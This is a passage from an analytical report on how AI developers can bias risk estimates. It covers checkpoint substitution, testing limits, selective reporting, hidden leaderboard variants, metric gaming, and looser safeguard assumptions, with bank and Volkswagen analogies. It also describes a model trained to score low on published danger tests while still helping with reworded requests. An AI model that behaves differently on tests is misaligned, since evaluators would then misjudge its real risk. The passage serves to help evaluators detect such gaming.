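| Past errors | No outcomes to compare yet | None given for the risk judgement | Published, including the worst |

SaferAI is the most open about its method, largely because it used public benchmarks and its own experts' answers, so it had no developer's secrets to protect. Critics can change almost any figure in its models, but they can't yet check against real events whether the results are too high or too low. METR had more information about the system it assessed but published less of the reasoning behind its verdict. OpenAI published the best record of errors, but outsiders have to trust its count of what happened.

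METR could make its reports easier to check without revealing anything about how OpenAI trains its models. It could replace "unlikely" with a range of probabilities. It could also list the questions on the checklist and say which answers its conclusion depends on, even if the answers stayed confidential.

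## How developers can influence inputs and assumptions

A developer usually gains when estimates of its system's risk are low and estimates of its benefits are high. A high risk estimate can delay a release, require expensive safeguards or restrict who may use the system. If a model would earn a hypothetical $100 million a month, a two-month delay would cost the developer $200 million. Developers sometimes benefit from higher risk estimates, because a reputation for dangerous capabilities can impress investors, and a developer with strong safeguards may welcome strict estimates that burden its rivals. But shortly before a release, most of the pressure is to lower the risk estimate.

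The developer can act on this incentive even when an independent party does the calculation. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. Developers can also influence the assessment's inputs.

Suppose a developer argues that ransomware damage with its new system would be $20.3 million a year, not $49.5 million. The developer may be gaming the estimate by picking assumptions that lower it. Its staff may be sincerely optimistic about the safeguards they built. Or they may be right because they know more about ransomware gangs than the estimator does. The figure is the same in each case, so to correct it, an estimator only needs to know which inputs and assumptions the developer influenced and in which direction, not the developer's motive.

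### Inputs that the developer supplies

| Input | How it can move the estimate | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint and tools | A weaker version looks less dangerous; a specially tuned one looks more useful | Confirm that the tested version is the one on sale, and repeat some tests after release |
| Testing time and computing budget | Tight limits lower measured capability | Test at several limits and report whether scores are still rising |
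| Capability elicitation | Half-hearted prompting lowers measured capability | Have a second team try to beat the first team's score |
| Training aimed at known tests | Raises scores for usefulness, or lowers scores for danger | Use secret or reworded test items |
| Selective reporting | Leaves the best scores for usefulness and the lowest for danger | Register every test in advance and publish every result |

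In the clearest case of a substituted model, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in Chatbot Arena in 2025 that was not the one it released. Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by public vote, said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The site then added the public version. This substitution made a model look more useful, but a developer could also make one look safer by giving an estimator an early checkpoint. AISI's results for two versions of Claude Mythos Preview differed enough to show that even an honest choice of checkpoint can affect the results.

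McFadyen and colleagues found that a low token limit can take about 12 points off a model's score on some benchmarks. A developer who sets the limit, or gives outsiders only a week with the model, can therefore influence the result. The estimator can't tell from a single score whether the limit mattered.

Testing effort is harder to check than computing, because nobody can count the prompts a tester didn't think of. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve safety frameworks 10% or less for how well they account for abilities a model could gain from fine-tuning, better tools and similar improvements. No company scored above 25% for letting third parties vet or contribute to its testing procedures. Most developers have therefore promised little about how much effort they will put into testing, and the decision remains largely theirs.

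Developers can also train a model to do well on a particular test. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of one model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of test questions drawn from the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%, though the model improved little on other tasks. The site's operators object that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would gain as much in live voting. This is fair, but the result is still a concern for an estimator who relies on a fixed set of questions. A developer could lower a model's score on a test of danger by training it to refuse the published questions, even if it still answered slightly reworded versions.

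Selective reporting can make a model appear less capable without any change to the model. Suppose a model can complete an attack in 30% of attempts. A developer runs five tests of ten attempts each and reports only the one with the fewest successes. That test will have 1.4 successes on average, so the reported rate will be about 14%. The reported results are real, but a reader who sees only that test cannot know about the other four.

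### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Singh and colleagues studied this on a real leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, much as chess organisations turn wins into ratings. A model with a 40-point lead wins about 56% of direct comparisons.

Singh and colleagues examined records of about two million comparisons on Chatbot Arena and found that companies could test several unreleased variants of a model at once without having to publish the scores. Between January and March 2025, they counted ten private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Including the site's separate leaderboard for images, Meta's total was 43. The researchers did not have the private scores, so they can't say how many points Meta gained.

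The researchers estimated the possible gain by entering their own models. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, and four models from other companies or labs ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the practice, but the paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 50 points from 20 variants in one place and about 100 points from ten in another.

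LMArena, which runs the site, rejects the larger figure in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. It says this gain disappears as new votes arrive. It also says the policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any company may use it.

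The expected gain from publishing only the best of several scores depends on how many scores there are and how widely they vary. The table assumes that scores follow a bell curve, with spread measured by the standard deviation.

| Variants tested | Gain with a spread of 5 points | Gain with a spread of 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 11 |
| 10 | 8 | 31 |
| 27 | 10 | 40 |
| 50 | 11 | 45 |

The first column of gains, which matches LMArena's figure, describes identical models whose scores differ only by luck. Singh and colleagues' 50-point gain from 20 variants would require a spread of about 27 points in the variants' scores, which is plausible only if some variants really are better at winning votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical reply, argues that such differences are not a problem, because a benchmark should help developers find their best model.

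This argument is good if votes measure what the reader wants to know. But a developer can win votes by tuning a variant to please voters, as with Maverick, and new votes would not remove that advantage. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separately estimates the gain from publishing the best of 27 variants at between 32 and 56 points, depending on the test setup. It used only 4,676 comparisons in total, whereas a typical model has about 3,464 votes of its own at launch, so the gain on the live site would presumably be smaller.

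Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several Cohere employees co-wrote the paper, and Cohere competes on the leaderboard, while LMArena needs people to trust its scores. In a later post, Willison complained that LMArena's first reply had skipped the main issue, which was that companies could test dozens of variants and publish only the best score.

The site has since changed some of its rules. LMArena at first promised to mark a score as provisional if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the score of any model tested anonymously before its release stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Companies that offer a model on the site before its general release must also confirm in writing that it is identical to the version they will release. These rules address lucky scores and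 substituted models, but companies may still test several variants privately, withdraw them and leave their scores unpublished. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score and to limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time.

An outsider who can't see a developer's hidden tests can still ask how many it would take to explain a result. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate the largest number of unpublished variants at which a model's lead would remain statistically convincing. The number depends on how similar the variants are, because near-identical ones give a developer fewer chances of a lucky score. Of the 394 leads of one model over the next that they examined on the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 were too small to be convincing even with no hidden variants. One of the other three would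 stop being convincing if the developer had tried three or more hidden variants.

An inflated top score alone is poor evidence of gaming. Luck can inflate the top score even if every developer submits only one model and follows the rules, because the highest-scoring model probably benefited from luck as well as ability. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that this effect overstates the leading score by more than one percentage point on 7 of 14 benchmarks.

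### Measures that improve while harm stays the same

A developer that reports every result may still be able to improve a measure without reducing harm. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, prove when this is possible for recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts and videos people see. In their model, a regulator publishes a measure of harmful content and a limit on it, and the platform picks whatever earns it the most within that limit.

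The weakness is that the same harmful content can appear in several forms, such as a video with different captions. In one of Burnat and Davidson's examples, a detector scores the original form of a harmful item 0.95 and a reworded form 0.15, although both are equally harmful. A platform that showed only the reworded item would average 0.15 and stay under a limit of 0.20. Burnat and Davidson prove that this kind of manipulation is possible whenever two equivalent forms of harmful content get different scores.

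Their remedy gives every form the highest score that any equivalent form gets, so both versions in the example score 0.95 and swapping one for the other achieves nothing. They prove that this is the smallest correction that treats equivalent forms alike without lowering any item's score. Averaging the two scores would also remove the incentive to swap, but it would lower the score of the form the detector correctly flagged.

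The corrected score also limits how much harm can be present:

share of harmful content ≤ corrected average score ÷ lowest corrected score of any harmful item + error allowance.

In their synthetic example, the lowest corrected score of a harmful item is 0.85. If the classifications contain no errors, a platform that meets a limit of 0.20 can show at most 23.5% harmful content (0.20 ÷ 0.85). Under the most profitable strategy that meets the limit, 7.4% of the content is harmful, compared with 100% under the uncorrected measure.

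An estimator could use the same idea for dangerous questions. If a model helps with 2% of requests in their published wording but 40% when testers rephrase them, the score should be 40%. Training the model on the published wording would then be pointless. But the proof covers only forms the regulator has already listed, and people who want to misuse a chatbot keep inventing new phrasings. It also requires the regulator to judge correctly which forms are equivalent. A low average error rate isn't enough, because a platform could concentrate on the few items the regulator has wrongly classified as harmless. Burnat and Davidson tested their method on invented data, not on a working platform or a frontier AI system.

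### Assumptions about the release

A developer can also affect an estimate by proposing assumptions or describing its plans. Most of these choices affect the risk figure, but revising a threshold changes only the limit the figure is compared with.

| Assumption | How it can favour release | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Counting rivals' similar systems lowers the uplift | Also report the result against a fixed past date |
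| Scenario list | Every omission lowers the total | Let outsiders add scenarios and choose some at random |
| Effectiveness of safeguards | High effectiveness reduces the harm counted | Have outsiders attack the safeguards, and report the estimate without them |
| Scale of release | Fewer expected users means less harm | State the number of users above which the estimate lapses |
| Threshold | A looser or vaguer limit is easier to meet | Fix it before testing, and publish reasons for every change |

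If a rival's system had already raised ransomware damage to $45 million, a developer could say that its own release adds only $4.5 million, instead of $29.5 million. Unlike the previous version, Google DeepMind's current framework lets the company justify a release on the grounds that it increases risk only slightly relative to competitors. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make a threat scenario possible. Stelling and colleagues note that a company with fixed limits could lose out to less careful rivals, which is a reason for such clauses. But an estimator can state both damage figures and let the decision-maker judge which one matters.

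Risk estimates exclude scenarios that nobody has listed. Nine of the twelve frameworks scored zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored at most 10%. OpenAI's first framework had promised a dedicated team effort to identify new categories of risk. Developers may leave out this search simply because it is hard, but doing so lowers the estimate in the same way as deliberately omitting a scenario.

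Developers who can predict which scenarios will be tested can also prepare for those and neglect the others. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo et al., 2026) proposes choosing what to test partly at random, with more attention to areas where failure would do more harm. Security services use this method to plan patrols at Los Angeles International Airport. Suppose a developer can save $1 million by neglecting one of five areas, and the evaluator has time to examine two. If the developer knows which two, it can neglect one of the others without being caught. If the evaluator draws them at random, each area has a 40% chance of inspection, and neglecting one stops being profitable when getting caught costs more than $2.5 million. Kim and colleagues have not tested the idea on AI evaluations.

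The effectiveness of safeguards can matter more than any other assumption. In the ransomware example, assuming a 40% chance of getting past them reduced the uplift from $29.5 million to $11.8 million, and a 10% chance would reduce it to about $3 million. Developers know the most about their safeguards, but they also have the strongest incentive to believe they work. Yet ten of the twelve frameworks scored 10% or less on letting third parties repeat safeguard tests. xAI's February 2025 framework committed the company to having outside teams test its safeguards, but the August version dropped this commitment. The change makes mistakes about the safeguards harder to find, though it doesn't show that xAI overrates them.

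Scale is easy to understate because it depends on the developer's future decisions. An honest estimate for a release to fifty vetted companies becomes misleading if the developer opens the system to everyone three months later. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. For a limited release, the estimator could write that the estimate covers at most fifty companies and that any wider release needs a new estimate.

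Developers can change a threshold just when a model is about to cross it. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for models that could speed up AI research substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 compares the speed with "historical rates" and gives no figure. If a model made research 2.5 times as fast as in 2020 to 2024, the company could hardly deny that it had crossed the old threshold. Under the new one, it could argue that recent years of faster progress belong in the comparison.

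Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may have good reasons for such a change, such as learning that the original threshold was badly chosen. But without a published explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the company is correcting a mistake or backing away from a commitment, especially if the change comes shortly before an important release. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally in the third version of its policy, but it explained its reasons at length, so critics could dispute those reasons as well as the decision.

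### Four reductions of a fifth

Even moderate choices like these can change a decision. The $49.5 million estimate is the product of four factors, so small reductions in several of them compound.

| Factors lowered by a fifth | Expected damage | Uplift over the $20m baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | $49.5m | $29.5m |
| One | $39.6m | $19.6m |
| Two | $31.7m | $11.7m |
| Three | $25.3m | $5.3m |
| All four | $20.3m | $0.3m |

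Lowering all four values by 20% leaves 41% of the original damage (0.8⁴) but only about 1% of the uplift. The values become 20 gangs, 4.8 attempts per gang, a 12% chance of success and $1.76 million per success. A developer could give a plausible reason for each reduction. The system might attract no new gangs, existing gangs might use the time they save to prepare better instead of attacking more often, companies might patch their software faster, and victims might recover sooner from backups.

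All four values also fall within the estimator's own 90% ranges. For each factor, the estimator had given a 24% to 37% chance to values at least this low. Attempts and damage are now slightly below their baselines of 5 and $2 million, and a reader might object that the system is supposed to help the gangs. A developer could avoid this objection by leaving those two at the baseline. The estimate would then be $24 million, and 86% of the uplift would still have disappeared.

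The reductions can also reverse a release decision. Under the earlier rule, a developer may not release a system if there is more than a 10% chance that expected damage exceeds $100 million. With the original figures, the chance was 23%. If all four middle values fall by a fifth and the ranges keep the same proportions, the chance drops to about 5%, and the system passes. Lowering each factor by an eighth would also be enough for the system to pass.

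A sensitivity analysis that changes one factor at a time would miss much of this, because each reduction on its own lowers the damage by only a fifth. The estimator should also change all the disputed factors together, and report the effect on the uplift as well as on total damage. Restoring just one factor in the developer's $20.3 million estimate to its original value raises the uplift from $0.3 million to $5.3 million. A claim that the system adds almost no harm therefore depends on all four reductions being right.

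The estimator should also list every choice the developer influenced and record whether it raised or lowered the estimate. If the choices were independent and equally likely to go either way, four choices would all lower the estimate one time in sixteen, and ten would all lower it about one time in a thousand. If every choice did lower the estimate, that is evidence that the estimate is too low. It is not evidence that anybody cheated, because an honest optimist's outlook could affect every choice in the same way.

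### Banks that calculated their own risk

Banks have had a similar opportunity since regulators began letting them use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. A bank estimates the probability that each borrower will default, and the lower the estimate, the less capital it has to hold. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses data on individual loans to study the introduction of this system in Germany. Some loans remained under the older, fixed rules, which made it possible to compare loans to the same company in the same year under both systems.

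They found that banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. In an earlier version of their paper, they estimated that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than predicted. With a gap that size, if a bank predicted that 100 of 10,000 borrowers would default, 150 to 200 actually would. Banks reported lower risk for loans under the new system than for loans to the same companies under the old rules, but their forecasts for loans under the new system were less accurate.

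Banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as less risky. This suggests that their loan officers knew more about the risk than the regulatory models reflected, though other differences between the loans might explain part of the higher rates. Someone estimating an AI system's risks could check for a similar contradiction by comparing the developer's risk assessment with its sales material and revenue forecasts. For example, a developer that tells customers its model can do a week of an engineer's work should have to explain why it expects the model to hardly speed up a hacker's work.

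In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng examined another figure that banks calculate themselves. Each day a bank states a loss that its trading business should exceed on only 1% of days. If the figure is accurate, losses should exceed it on two or three days in a year of 250 trading days. Begley and colleagues found that when a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded the stated figure more often in the following quarter. Banks with little capital had the most to gain from a low figure, because regulators use it in setting how much capital banks must hold.

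Regulators already had a check for this. They count the days on which losses exceed the stated figure, and they increase the capital requirement if they find five or more in a year. Even an accurate model would reach five by chance in about one year in nine, so the penalty is small at first and grows with the count. The check limits underreporting but doesn't stop it, because a bank can benefit from a low figure now and face the penalty later. An AI developer could likewise profit from a release long before anyone knew whether its estimate had been too low.

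Estimators could make similar comparisons for frequent events, such as fraud or attempts to bypass safeguards, but not for catastrophes.

### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Road tests exposed the software that Volkswagen's diesel cars used to detect official emissions tests. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, attached portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit. The sample was tiny, but differences this large justified an investigation.

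The researchers discovered the discrepancy by measuring the same emissions in conditions the software wasn't designed to recognise. Repeating the official test more carefully would not have revealed it, because the cars passed every time. California's regulator then ran its own tests. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted using the software, after regulators had threatened not to approve its cars for the following year.

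Carmakers could also get better results without illegal software, because European fuel tests allowed them some freedom over details such as the car's weight, its tyres and the laboratory temperature. The International Council on Clean Transportation found that new cars' carbon dioxide emissions on the road exceeded the official figures by about 9% in 2001 and 42% in 2015. Some of the growth in this gap came from changes in the cars, but much of it came from carmakers making fuller use of the permitted choices. As with the four factors in the ransomware estimate, each choice could look minor while their combined effect was large. Regulators have since introduced a stricter laboratory test and require new cars to record their actual fuel consumption, so that officials can compare test results with ordinary driving.
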